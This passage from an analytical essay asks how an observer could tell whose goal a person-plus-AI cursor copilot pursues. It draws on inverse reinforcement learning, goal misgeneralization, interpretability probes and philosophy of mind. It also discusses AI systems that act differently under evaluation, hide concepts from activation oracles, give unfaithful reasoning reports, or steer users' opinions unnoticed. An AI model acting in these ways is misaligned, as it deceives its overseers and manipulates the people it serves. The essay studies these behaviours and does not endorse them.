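Suppose the signal from the implant is twice as likely if the person wants Y than if they want X, but the copilot starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of X. The combined odds are 2 to 1 in favour of X, so the copilot steers towards X. In natural log-odds in favour of X, the person's signal contributes −0.69 and the prior contributes 1.39, for a total of 0.69.

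If the copilot selects each item with the probability it assigns to the person wanting it, these two amounts are a version of *a* and *b*. In that case, *b* represents the copilot's expectation about the person and need not represent a rival goal. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.39, the copilot may have received an uninformative signal and selected what the person usually wants. But developers could also produce the same *b* by raising the prior for X because a clinic pays them for opened messages. Even an observer who knew α, *a* and *b* could therefore be wrong about whose goal the copilot was serving.

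The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) helps without first settling on one guess about the user's goal. It chooses actions that keep the expected remaining cost low, given its uncertainty about what the user wants. In the study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with a standard method that predicts a goal and then blends the user's input with the robot's. But their ratings were mixed, because they saw a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

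A robot can help people reach their goals and still leave some of them unhappy about how little control they had. Control may be something the person cares about and the copilot doesn't, and an observer needs a difference like that to tell their preferences apart. But the observer would have to see the pair give up speed for control. If the person values control highly but never gets it, the pair's choices won't reveal that preference.

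### Whether each component still has a definite part

These difficulties limit what anyone can infer from joint behaviour, but there may still be a fact about what each component wants or contributes. In the additive example, the person and the copilot were each assumed to have a definite goal, even though their selections didn't reveal it. Similarly, two spouses have their own tastes even if no economist can work them out from the couple's shopping.

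Dennett could accept this too. Besides moving a cursor, the person does many other things, such as talking to friends and complaining when the wrong item opens. On Dennett's view, the person's goal is the one that best predicts all of that behaviour, even if the pair's selections fit several goals equally well.

There may not always be a fact about how a contribution divides into influence and strength of preference. The numbers in the copilot's reward function have no fixed scale, and there is no obvious unit for comparing how much the copilot favours X with how much the person wants it. If someone claims that the person cares more but the copilot has more influence, there may be no fact that could make the claim true. This indeterminacy would affect the comparison between the two components, but each would still have its own ranking of X and Y.

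Exact values for *a* and *b* would not determine the pair's goal either. If both were 0.69, one observer could say that the pair has a single goal that both components contribute to equally, while another could say that two agents happen to have the same goal and share control of a cursor.

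## Testing rival interpretations in new situations

Agreement trials fit every interpretation equally well, so an observer who wants to choose between them has to change what the pair faces. Suppose the pair that selected X in 80 of 100 agreement trials now goes through 100 conflict trials. The person wants Y, the game of chess, and the copilot favours X, the physiotherapist's message. The pair selects X 70 times and Y 30 times. (This is not the pair whose full policy the observers knew, which selected the person's item two times in three.)

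### The arithmetic of 100 conflict trials

One simple interpretation is that the pair wants what the copilot favours and errs one time in five. It gives the new record a probability of 0.8⁷⁰ × 0.2³⁰. The matching interpretation for the person's goal gives it 0.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰. The log-likelihood of an interpretation is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the record, and here the copilot's lead is:

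(70 ln 0.8 + 30 ln 0.2) − (70 ln 0.2 + 30 ln 0.8) = 40 ln 4 = 55.5 nats

The record is more than 10²⁴ times as probable under the copilot interpretation as under the simple person interpretation. The two had fit the agreement trials equally well. The simple person interpretation predicts the record about 50 nats worse than a coin toss would.

Each interpretation combines a goal with an error rate, and the trials test the two together. Suppose the observer says that the pair has the person's goal and that the copilot spoils the movement on 20% of agreement trials and 70% of conflict trials. This fits the conflict trials 2.8 nats better than the simple copilot interpretation, which predicted 80 selections of X when there were 70. If the copilot interpretation may also have a separate error rate for conflict trials, the two fit equally well. To keep the copilot interpretation's 55.5-nat advantage,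 the observer must assume that a pair makes errors at about the same rate whichever member's goal it has. That is reasonable if the errors come from jitter in the equipment, but not if they come from a copilot that favours one option.

The additive model, in which the person contributes *a* to the log-odds of X and the copilot contributes *b*, now has a second equation. On conflict trials the person pulls the other way, so:

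*a* + *b* = ln(80/20) = 1.39

*b* − *a* = ln(70/30) = 0.85

Therefore *a* = 0.27 and *b* = 1.12. Acting alone, the person would get their own item 57% of the time, and the copilot would get its favourite 75% of the time.

With 100 trials of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about −0.06 to 0.59, so the observer can't rule out that the person contributes nothing. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many trials. The calculation assumes that the person signals as strongly for Y as for X, and that the copilot leans towards X by the same amount whatever signal it receives. If the signal for Y is twice as strong as the signal for X, then *a* is 0.18 for X and 0.36 for Y.

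### A person who wants to defer

One rival interpretation does exactly as well as the simple copilot interpretation on all 200 trials. Perhaps the person would enjoy a game of chess but wants the copilot to have the last word, because they know they put off reading about their exercises. The pair then has the person's goal, which is to do whatever the copilot favours. With an error rate of one in five, this interpretation also predicts X 80% of the time on both kinds of trial.

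More trials of the same kind won't distinguish the two interpretations. Retraining the copilot to favour a third item, Z, won't either, because a person who defers to the copilot would then want Z. The observer has to vary something that a willing person and an overridden person would treat differently. An off switch may not reveal the difference, because the cursor barely works without the copilot, and even someone who resents the copilot may leave it on.

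A better test offers the person two copilots that steer equally well, one that favours X and one that has no favourite. A person who wants to defer should pick the first. The person must choose through a channel that the copilot doesn't affect, such as speech, or the choice will be another joint output of the person and the copilot. If they repeatedly pick the neutral copilot, the observer can largely rule out deference. If they pick the one that favours X, they may want to defer or may just be used to it, so the observer needs another test.

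### How many environments it takes to identify a goal

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study mathematically how much a learner can infer by watching a human in a series of tasks. The human has the same private reward function θ in every task, such as a concern for courtesy when driving. Each task adds a reward *R* that the learner knows, such as points for parking. The human acts optimally for the sum of θ and *R*, and no single task can reveal θ.

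If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ quickly. Suppose a chooser who never errs can go either to X, whose worth θ(X) is between −1 and 1, or to a blank square worth 0. The chooser goes to X, so X is worth at least 0. The learner then attaches a penalty of 0.5 to X and the chooser goes to the blank square, so X is worth at most 0.5. The next penalty is 0.25. Each choice shows whether θ(X) + *R*(X) is above or below zero, where *R*(X) is the penalty written as a negative reward. This halves the range of possible values, which is only about 0.002 wide after ten tasks. The same ten tasks can measure every other item at once, as long as the learner sees what the chooser would do from each starting point.

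Amin and colleagues add that a slightly more complicated proof works if the experimenter can change the environment instead of adding bonuses or penalties. Amin and Singh (2016) studied that setting in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the experimenter selects a sequence of environments and sees an optimal policy for each. An experimenter who can add known rewards to the tasks can find θ up to a constant added to all the rewards, which never affects behaviour. An experimenter who can change only the environment can't determine the scale of the rewards either, because doubling them all doesn't change which policies are optimal.

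The bonus method is awkward to apply to the cursor pair. A payment can motivate the person but not the copilot, which responds to rewards only during training. To offer a bonus to the pair as a whole, the experimenter would have to pay the person, retrain the copilot, and decide how large a change in training is equivalent to ten dollars.

In ordinary use, where circumstances determine the tasks, the guarantee no longer holds, because the same task might repeat, as it did in the agreement trials. Amin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. Their learner proposes a policy for each task, and the human shows it the right one whenever the proposal is noticeably bad. The number of such mistakes is at most proportional to *d*² log(*d*/ε), where *d* is how many numbers the learner has to find out and ε is the loss the human will tolerate. The learner can do well on familiar tasks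 without knowing θ, and it learns from its mistakes on unfamiliar ones. This weaker guarantee requires a human who can demonstrate what they want, but when a person corrects the cursor through the same copilot, the copilot has already altered the demonstration.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that are Boltzmann-rational rather than perfect. A single environment leaves the same kind of freedom as potential shaping. For the agent's policy π and *any* function *v* that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

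*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

produces exactly that policy. Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, γ is the discount factor, and *T* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The observer sees only how good each action is in total and can't separate what it brings at once from what it brings later.

A second environment can separate rival interpretations. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or if the same actions lead them to different states, their two policies are typically enough to find the reward function up to a constant. This requires the pair of environments to be what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. Each environment has one unknown value per state, and the two policies give equations that link these values. The pair is value-distinguishing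 if the equations leave only the constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the reward in this way.

The cursor that moves between X and Y at each step meets the requirement if the pair's discount factor changes from 0.5 to 0.9. A reward function for this pair consists of four numbers, one for each combination of where the cursor is and where the pair sends it. Each of the two policies supplies two probabilities, the chance of choosing X from each position. Behaviour can't reveal a constant added to all four rewards, so three of these probabilities are enough to determine the rewards up to that constant. The fourth tests whether the same reward function fits both policies. There might be no such function if the copilot prevailed when the pair was impatient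 and the person prevailed when it was patient. If none fits, the observer has evidence that the pair doesn't have one stable goal, at least if she is right about how the pair makes errors.

The theorem assumes that she knows λ and that it takes the form the model requires. It also assumes that the reward function is the same in both environments. A new layout that weakens the implant's signal changes how much the implant steers as well as where the steering leads, so neither assumption is safe. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't turn into large errors in the reward. Comparing discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 satisfies the theorem but would be nearly useless in practice.

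### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by this kind of experiment. An agent, roughly, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides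 the wrong way.

The experimenter can then find out which outcome the mouse wants for its own sake. She makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. An observer could use the same method to find out whether the pair that opens the clinic's messages wants the message or the payment, which watching alone couldn't show. Suppose the clinic starts paying a flat fee regardless of what anyone opens, and the company then changes which icon opens the message. If the pair keeps finding the message, it wants it for some reason other than the fee. This test works only if the pair has a chance to learn about both changes.

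Applied to a composite system, the test can give different answers at different times. Suppose the icons stay where they are, but icon X now opens the chess game and icon Y opens the message. Someone tells the person. The copilot, which reads only positions, keeps steering to icon X until the company retrains it to find the message again. With the contributions from the conflict trials, the additive model predicts:

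| Stage | Icon X opens | Pair selects icon X | Chess opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The message | 70% | 30% |
| The person knows about the change | Chess | 80% | 80% |
| The company has retrained the copilot | Chess | 30% | 30% |

In the first stage, the pair mostly does what the copilot favours, but when it adapts, it does so in the person's favour, because only the person can adapt. An observer who stopped there would conclude that the pair is trying to play chess, but after the retraining she would conclude the opposite.

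Kenton and colleagues note that if someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. By their definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, since these stop changing once training ends. They accept that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but think it reflects where simple agents get much of their goal-directedness. On this view, anyone testing the copilot's goal in the cursor pair has to include the company.

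The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves out the thing a system values, the method will label whatever leads to it as the valued outcome. For example, if her model includes the opened item but not the clinic's payment, she will find that the pair values opening the message. If she leaves out a decision, the method will label its effects as decisions, so a model without the copilot's steering may present the final selection as a decision. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose is still better than a record of selections, because once two observers agree on the variables, they can run an experiment that could show either of them to be wrong.

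The method merges two agents in one case that Kenton and colleagues describe. A human and a robot share a utility function, but only the human knows the preferences it depends on, and the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error, which occurs because the example breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it. The result looks less like an error if the question is whether a person and a copilot form one agent. If the copilot had the person's satisfaction as its own objective, no change to the consequences of their actions would make the two work toward different outcomes, and an observer would lose little by treating them as one.

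### Goals that separate after training

The developers of a copilot can create this problem unintentionally. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent still avoided obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

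Both goals led to the same behavior in every training level, so these levels were agreement trials. Moving the coin produced a conflict trial, in which the two goals led to different behavior. The reward had always been for the coin, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from a perfect record of the rewards would have been wrong. Similarly, if the messages a user wanted during training were always at the top of the screen, a copilot could learn to aim for the top of the screen instead of the messages the user wants.

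Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later studied whether developers can prevent this by including conflict trials in the training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the two goals call for different behaviour in only a few training levels, so an agent that maximises its average reward loses very little by getting those levels wrong. They instead used methods that search for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible result. In simple grid worlds these methods were more robust, though they didn't always succeed. A handful of conflict trials among thousands of ordinary screens may therefore teach the copilot very little unless the developers give them extra weight.

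In a more recent case of behaviour that continued when it no longer served a purpose, a language model kept fetching a key after Arghal and colleagues had removed the door. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the model still usually reached its goal, so a test that recorded only success would have missed this behaviour.

### What studies of real pairs have measured

The wearable system from UCLA closely resembles the running example. Lee and colleagues tested it on one participant with paralysis and three without (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2025). In the cursor task, one of eight targets around a circle turned green, and the participant had 24 seconds to move the cursor there and hold it in place for half a second. With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many targets, according to the abstract reproduced in Special Education Today.

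In one of the robotic arm tasks, participants had to move one block to a cross, with four blocks and four crosses on the table. The participant with paralysis succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without it and in 63 of 80 with it.

The researchers told participants which target to reach, and the copilot was there to help them reach it, so these were not conflict trials. The pair became much better at doing what the person was trying to do, which is good evidence that the copilot helped. But the trials didn't test what would happen if the copilot favoured a particular target. An incident in some early trials came close to such a test. The arm picked up a block only if that block scored highest on a formula that combined its position with the direction in which the user was steering, and on one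 occasion it picked up the wrong block. The researchers could call this an error because they had prescribed the order of the blocks. In ordinary use, an onlooker with no prescribed order to check against could not have told from the arm's action alone that it had picked up the wrong block.

Lee and colleagues used the logic of a conflict trial for a different purpose. People usually look where they want a cursor to go, and electrodes on the head also pick up electrical signals from eye movements. A decoder of brain activity might therefore learn to follow the eyes while appearing to follow the intended movement. To separate the two, the researchers showed each instruction, such as "Left Leg", at any of eight places on the screen, so that where people looked to read it did not indicate which action it named. When they later tried to recover the instruction's position from the decoder's internal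 state, they did not consistently beat the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Researchers could use the same equipment to run a proper conflict experiment. They would bias the copilot towards one block, such as the leftmost, prompt each block equally often, and count how often the arm took the leftmost block when the prompt named another. Since the prompts would come from the researchers, the experiment would still test a person following instructions, who may not produce the same signal as a person who badly wants something.

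Writing assistants are more loosely coupled to their users, but the conflict is easier to see. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant configured to suggest text that argued for one side. Independent judges rated the opinions in the finished posts, and the writers then answered a survey about their own views. People whose assistant praised social media expressed more favourable opinions of it, both in their posts and in the survey, than those whose assistant criticised it.

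The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so some people must have written with one that disagreed with them. In that sense the experiment contained conflict trials. But it compared group averages, so it doesn't show how often the assistant prevailed over a writer who had firmly held the opposite view.

### When testing changes the pair

The survey results point to a problem for every method that relies on several situations. The theorems about multiple environments assume that the reward function stays the same across them. If the copilot changes what the person wants from one environment to the next, the observer is measuring different goals.

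Suppose that after weeks of opening the physiotherapist's messages, the person comes to want the message on 30 of the 100 evenings the observer recorded as conflict trials. On those 30 evenings the pair would select X 80% of the time, which accounts for 24 of the 70 selections. The other 46 come from the 70 real conflict trials, where the log-odds are ln(46/24) = 0.65, so the person's contribution is 0.37 rather than 0.27. The observer has underestimated the person's influence over the cursor because she asked about their wishes only once, at the start. She has also missed the copilot's influence over the person. If the shift continued, every evening would become an agreement trial and the pair would look perfectly loyal.

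Asking people whether the machine has influenced them may not reveal whether it has. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that most participants didn't notice their assistant's bias or its effect on them. Warning participants about the bias didn't reduce its effect.

A copilot might change people's wishes as a side effect, or because doing so helps it reach its objective. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues show how an experiment could distinguish the two, using a system that recommends content. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that developers reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted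 differently to recommendations, those clicks would be different, and so would the model and what the system learns to recommend. The system's policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

A copilot may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A cursor copilot could behave differently under test without being nearly as sophisticated. If test screens always show two items and a green prompt, training could leave it with one way of steering on those screens and another everywhere else. A company could also arrange this on purpose, as Volkswagen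 did with software that reduced a car's emissions when it detected an emissions test. The best protection is to collect conflict trials from ordinary use, when the person happens to have said aloud what they want.

Even honest tests cover few of the situations that could arise. Ten items can make up 1,013 different screens with at least two items each, even ignoring how the items are arranged and what kind of day the person has had. The 100 conflict trials all used the same one. For any set of tests, one can describe a goal that matches the copilot's on every screen in the set and the person's on all the others. Most such goals are as contrived as "grue", but "follow the copilot on health and the person on everything else" is not, and it fits the conflict trials as well as "follow the copilot" does.

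### Why a goal should predict new behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has raised an objection that applies to all of these tests. Suppose an agent is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well. Shah asks why an observer should expect a goal that fits everything she has seen so far to keep predicting correctly in circumstances unlike any she has seen. He was thinking of arguments that an AI with the wrong goal would cause human extinction. None of the behaviour used to attribute the goal involved human extinction, so a good fit to that behaviour can't by itself justify the prediction. He thinks the justification has to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends across many systems, or the kinds of solution a training method tends to find.

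A defender of Dennett's definition replied that an observer can require an interpretation to keep predicting a system's behavior in new situations as well as fit its past behavior, and can count the system as an agent only if the interpretation does both. The defender agreed that building such an interpretation takes further assumptions about how the system works, but held that these assumptions explain why the interpretation succeeds and don't change what it means to be an agent.

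The reply protects the definition but gives the observer no more reason to trust her next prediction, because under the stricter requirement she can't yet know whether the system counts as an agent. Shah seems to be right about this, and the defender largely concedes it. The economists whom Cao and colleagues cite faced a related problem. Robert Lucas pointed out that a model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when a government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. His remedy was to find the goals behind the decisions. Shah objects that a goal inferred from past decisions could fail for the same reason, unless something about the system keeps that goal from changing.

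Suppose that tomorrow all the labels on the cursor pair's screen appear in a different language, which no trial has tested. "The pair wants what the copilot favours" fits 150 of the 200 selections so far, but we can't tell from that whether it will still fit after the change. An observer who knows that the copilot receives only positions and past clicks can predict that it will steer as before, and that any difference will come from the person being unable to read the labels.

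## Looking inside the components and at their history

Knowing what the copilot can read helped the observer predict how it will steer, and more knowledge of this kind might also settle what the pair wants. She could examine the person's brain and the copilot's network, find out how each developed, or ask them.

### Fodor's realism and Dennett's reply

Dennett's argument that two accounts of Ella could be equally good depends on Fodor being wrong. Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if they are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. As Dennett describes the view, a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, and from outside we see it obscured by slips and other noise. The program that printed Dennett's noisy black bars worked this way. If people do too, someone who could look inside Ella's head could find out whether Brown or Jones had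 described her real beliefs.

Dennett replies that an orderly pattern need not come from an orderly mechanism, and he illustrates this with a second set of frames. In the first frame, black dots cluster loosely around five positions along each row. A simple program then picks three dots at random, one above the other, and gives them all the colour of the majority. After it has done this many times, bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although no step draws a bar. Similarly, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett suspects that beliefs seem so definite largely because people put them into words, which are discrete.

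He claims only to have shown that Fodor's view goes well beyond the evidence, not to have refuted it. Engel (1995) objects in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* that patterns are too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how they relate to physical processes.

Even if Fodor is right about people, his view may not give the cursor pair a single goal. Suppose a scan finds a structure in the person's brain that represents the game of chess and one in the copilot that represents the position of the physiotherapist's message. The two structures push the cursor in different directions. Anna can say that the person's structure is the hidden process and the copilot adds the noise, while Ben can say the reverse. Both interpretations correspond to something inside the pair. A strict follower of Fodor might answer that neither structure belongs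 to the pair as a whole, so the pair has no goal.

### Training a classifier to detect goals

Researchers can look inside a neural network with a probe, usually a small program. They train it to recognise something from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to build a classifier that recognises goal-directedness itself.

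They begin with policies in small decision problems. Some policies are random. Others are nearly optimal for a reward function that the researchers chose at random. In a third group the reward function is also sparse, meaning that it rewards only a few states or steps, so a good policy has to look far ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is how much more likely one of these methods is to produce it than a less goal-directed method. If the training data contain equal numbers of optimised and random policies, the score for a policy π is:

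G(π) = P(π | optimised) / P(π | random) = P(optimised | π) / (1 − P(optimised | π))

A policy gets a score of 4 if a classifier assigns an 80% probability to its being optimised. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores for goal-directedness did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

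A language model has far too many possible policies for this method, so Xu and Rivera varied how they trained the model instead. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 2 on maths problems using its error on a single random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and another copy using its errors on every token. They regarded the first as analogous to sparse reward. A classifier trained to distinguish the two copies by their activations also worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems. It rated sparse training most likely for a model trained on one token per text, less likely for one trained on ten, and least likely for one trained on all of them.

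The classifier detected a trace of the training method. The experiment didn't test its assumption that learning from one random token per text makes a model more goal-directed. The score also doesn't identify a goal, so a copilot that served the person could score the same as one that served the clinic.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that a probe of this kind learns from examples its designers chose rather than from a definition of a goal. The designers hope it will generalise correctly, but without an exact criterion they can't easily check whether it does. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different networks may realise the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that probes given a network's raw weights did no better than chance at identifying its task. But raw weights are an unusually hard test, because reordering a network's internal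 units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Most probes read activations on known inputs, so this experiment is less relevant to them than the objection about examples.

That objection applies to the copilot. Suppose a developer trains a probe on agreement trials, where both goals favour X in some trials and Y in others. Even if the probe labels every trial correctly, it may have detected either the copilot's estimate of what the person wants or what the copilot favours, since the two never differed. The developer needs conflict trials to separate them, and she has to decide which of the two she is looking for before she can label those trials.

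### What researchers can read from a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know a network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be, as well as which concepts are active in it. His ideal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

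Suppose part of the copilot's network becomes active whenever there is an item at the top left of the screen. The copilot might be registering the item or aiming for it. According to Chalmers, philosophers interpret such a state by looking at what normally causes it and what it causes in turn. Researchers have used both kinds of evidence to study a network trained on the board game Othello. They used a probe to read from the activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activations to indicate the other colour, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

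This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But Chalmers points out that probes don't obviously extend from belief-like states to goals, because whoever trains the probe needs independent information about what the goals are. Anyone can check a probe's output about a piece against the board, but we have nothing comparable for checking the copilot's goals.

Arghal and colleagues illustrate the uses and limits of probes. They used one to reconstruct a rough map of the maze from a language model's activations. Even on the largest grids, 15 squares by 15, the probe's best guess at the goal square was off by less than two steps on average. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the reconstructed map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than a weak goal. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not have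 told which. But the researchers had told the model which square to reach, so the probe found where the model located its assigned goal and could not have shown that the model had some other goal. When they replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once. They say that the causal link between the map and the behaviour remains to be established.

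A newer tool is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such "oracles" were better than earlier interpretability methods at recovering secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. An oracle might expose a copilot whose developers had secretly trained it to favour the clinic. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles still often make things up. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle given further training on a model that hides a particular concept can learn not to report that concept, instead of getting better at detecting it. An oracle's findings depend on how it was trained, as Rajcic and Søgaard said of probes.

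*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds that current methods only partly explain many behaviours and are hard to apply to the largest models. Some methods study a simplified stand-in for the network, which may reach the same outputs by a different route, so the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in. The survey also leaves open whether a network has one correct description of its mechanism or several valid ones. If it has several, two observers who had both seen everything inside the copilot could still disagree about the copilot alone.

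### Decoding what the person intends

Researchers also train classifiers on brain recordings, and these need labels too. In the UCLA experiments, the labels came from instructions, so the decoder learned which brain activity accompanied an instructed movement. Such a decoder can detect "right" without detecting why the person wants to go right. They might want to reach the chess game, or just to get away from the message on the left. Chalmers says that we have something like a thought log for human beings only in a piecemeal way, based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known correlations with brain states.

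Still, even a crude decoder could help. If the person's signal pointed right and the cursor went left, the observer would have some evidence of a conflict on that trial without asking anyone. She would know more about what the person wanted and how often the copilot prevails. But someone who thinks the pair wants whatever the copilot favours could accept all this evidence without changing their mind.

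### Purposes that come from selection

The copilot receives only positions and past clicks, so someone who could read its network perfectly might find a tendency towards the top left of the screen and nothing about physiotherapy. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point with a mouse that is looking for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If they are right that the mouse is looking for cheese, something outside its head must help to make that true.

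The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a thing's purpose comes from its history of selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its purpose is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A thing can have a purpose it rarely achieves. Sperm are for fertilizing eggs, for example, though most never do. Learning and training can also select. If training kept the changes to the copilot that led to more opened messages, then the purpose of its steering is to get messages opened, even though nothing inside it represents a message.

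Purposes of this kind can differ from the goals that best predict behaviour. Training selected the CoinRun agent for reaching the coin, so on Millikan's view the agent malfunctioned when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. But to predict its next move, it would be better to assume that its goal was to go right. Dennett thinks that even nature's purposes are a matter of interpretation, while Millikan thinks that history fixes the purpose and that the beliefs and desires we ascribe are our best guesses about it. She accepts that the history is sometimes ambiguous. If the company rewarded the copilot for every click in its log, and every opened message added a click, training may have selected for opening messages or for filling the log. But she expects such ambiguities to stay local, whereas Dennett thinks that they can affect a whole interpretation.

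Suppose the company connected this person to this copilot last spring. Evolution and a lifetime of learning shaped what the person wants, and training on clicks shaped the copilot. But no earlier pairs like this one survived because of what they did together, so on a strict reading the pair has no purpose of its own. Millikan accepts that her view even implies that an exact duplicate of a person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would have no beliefs or desires.

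She also allows new things to inherit purposes from whatever produced them. When a chameleon turns a colour that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the purpose of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it has that purpose. The cursor's path could inherit a purpose in the same way, but it has two producers. On an evening when the person wants chess, the path inherits one purpose from the person's intention and another from the copilot's training.

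Over a year, the pair might also acquire a history in which the person gives up ways of signalling that don't work and the company withdraws versions of the copilot that do badly. The way the two work together then persists because of what it achieves. But the person keeps the habits that lead to chess, while the company keeps the version that earns the most from the clinic. If the same arrangement is best for both, the history fits the rival interpretations equally well, as the agreement trials do.

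### Whether an AI's goals belong to its designers

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system's agency depends on human goals. Unlike an animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, an AI system's ultimate goals come from people, though the system may find its own way to them and set itself smaller goals along the way. Popa's example is an app that monitors its users' mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. This is sensible because the designers want to encourage people to seek help, a reason the software alone doesn't provide.

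Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility, which she traces to the designers and sometimes to others, such as the doctors who judged the app suitable for a patient. Applying her argument to the cursor pair, like applying the AI-stance, turns a conflict between a person and a machine into one between a person and a company. This description is better if someone has to answer for the unwanted messages.

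It doesn't settle which side is right, because both now have human goals. Her argument also fits badly if the copilot's preference for the top left is an accident of training that nobody wanted. She could say that the copilot is failing to pursue its designers' goal. That may be right about responsibility, but an observer who ignored the accidental preference would keep making wrong predictions.

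### Who speaks for the pair

We normally settle doubts about what someone wants by asking, and we accept the answer unless we have a reason not to. If the person says aloud, "I wanted to play chess", that is strong but imperfect evidence that they did. Dennett's suspicion about words applies here, because someone half inclined towards each option still has to name one. The copilot may also have influenced the wish before the person put it into words.

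The evidence is much weaker if the person answers by choosing a word with the cursor. Suppose the copilot favours the word "message" as strongly as it favours the message itself. The pair selected the message on 70% of conflict trials, when the person wanted chess, and on 80% of agreement trials, when the person wanted the message. The answer "message" is then only 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 times as likely from someone who wanted the message as from someone who wanted chess. The answer "chess" is slightly stronger evidence, being 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 times as likely from someone who wanted chess. If the person could speak, and named the right item 99 times in 100, the ratio would be 99.

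A copilot that used language could also report on itself, but Chalmers notes that the reasoning language models write out is often an inaccurate and incomplete account of their internal processing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites findings that the confidence a model expresses in writing doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its activations. An observer therefore has less reason to trust the copilot's account of itself than the person's.

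That still doesn't make the person the pair's spokesperson. A club's secretary can say what the club wants because the members gave them that role. The pair has no such arrangement, so reading "I wanted chess" as "we wanted chess" requires a rule that the person speaks for both.

### Whether the components' goals determine the pair's

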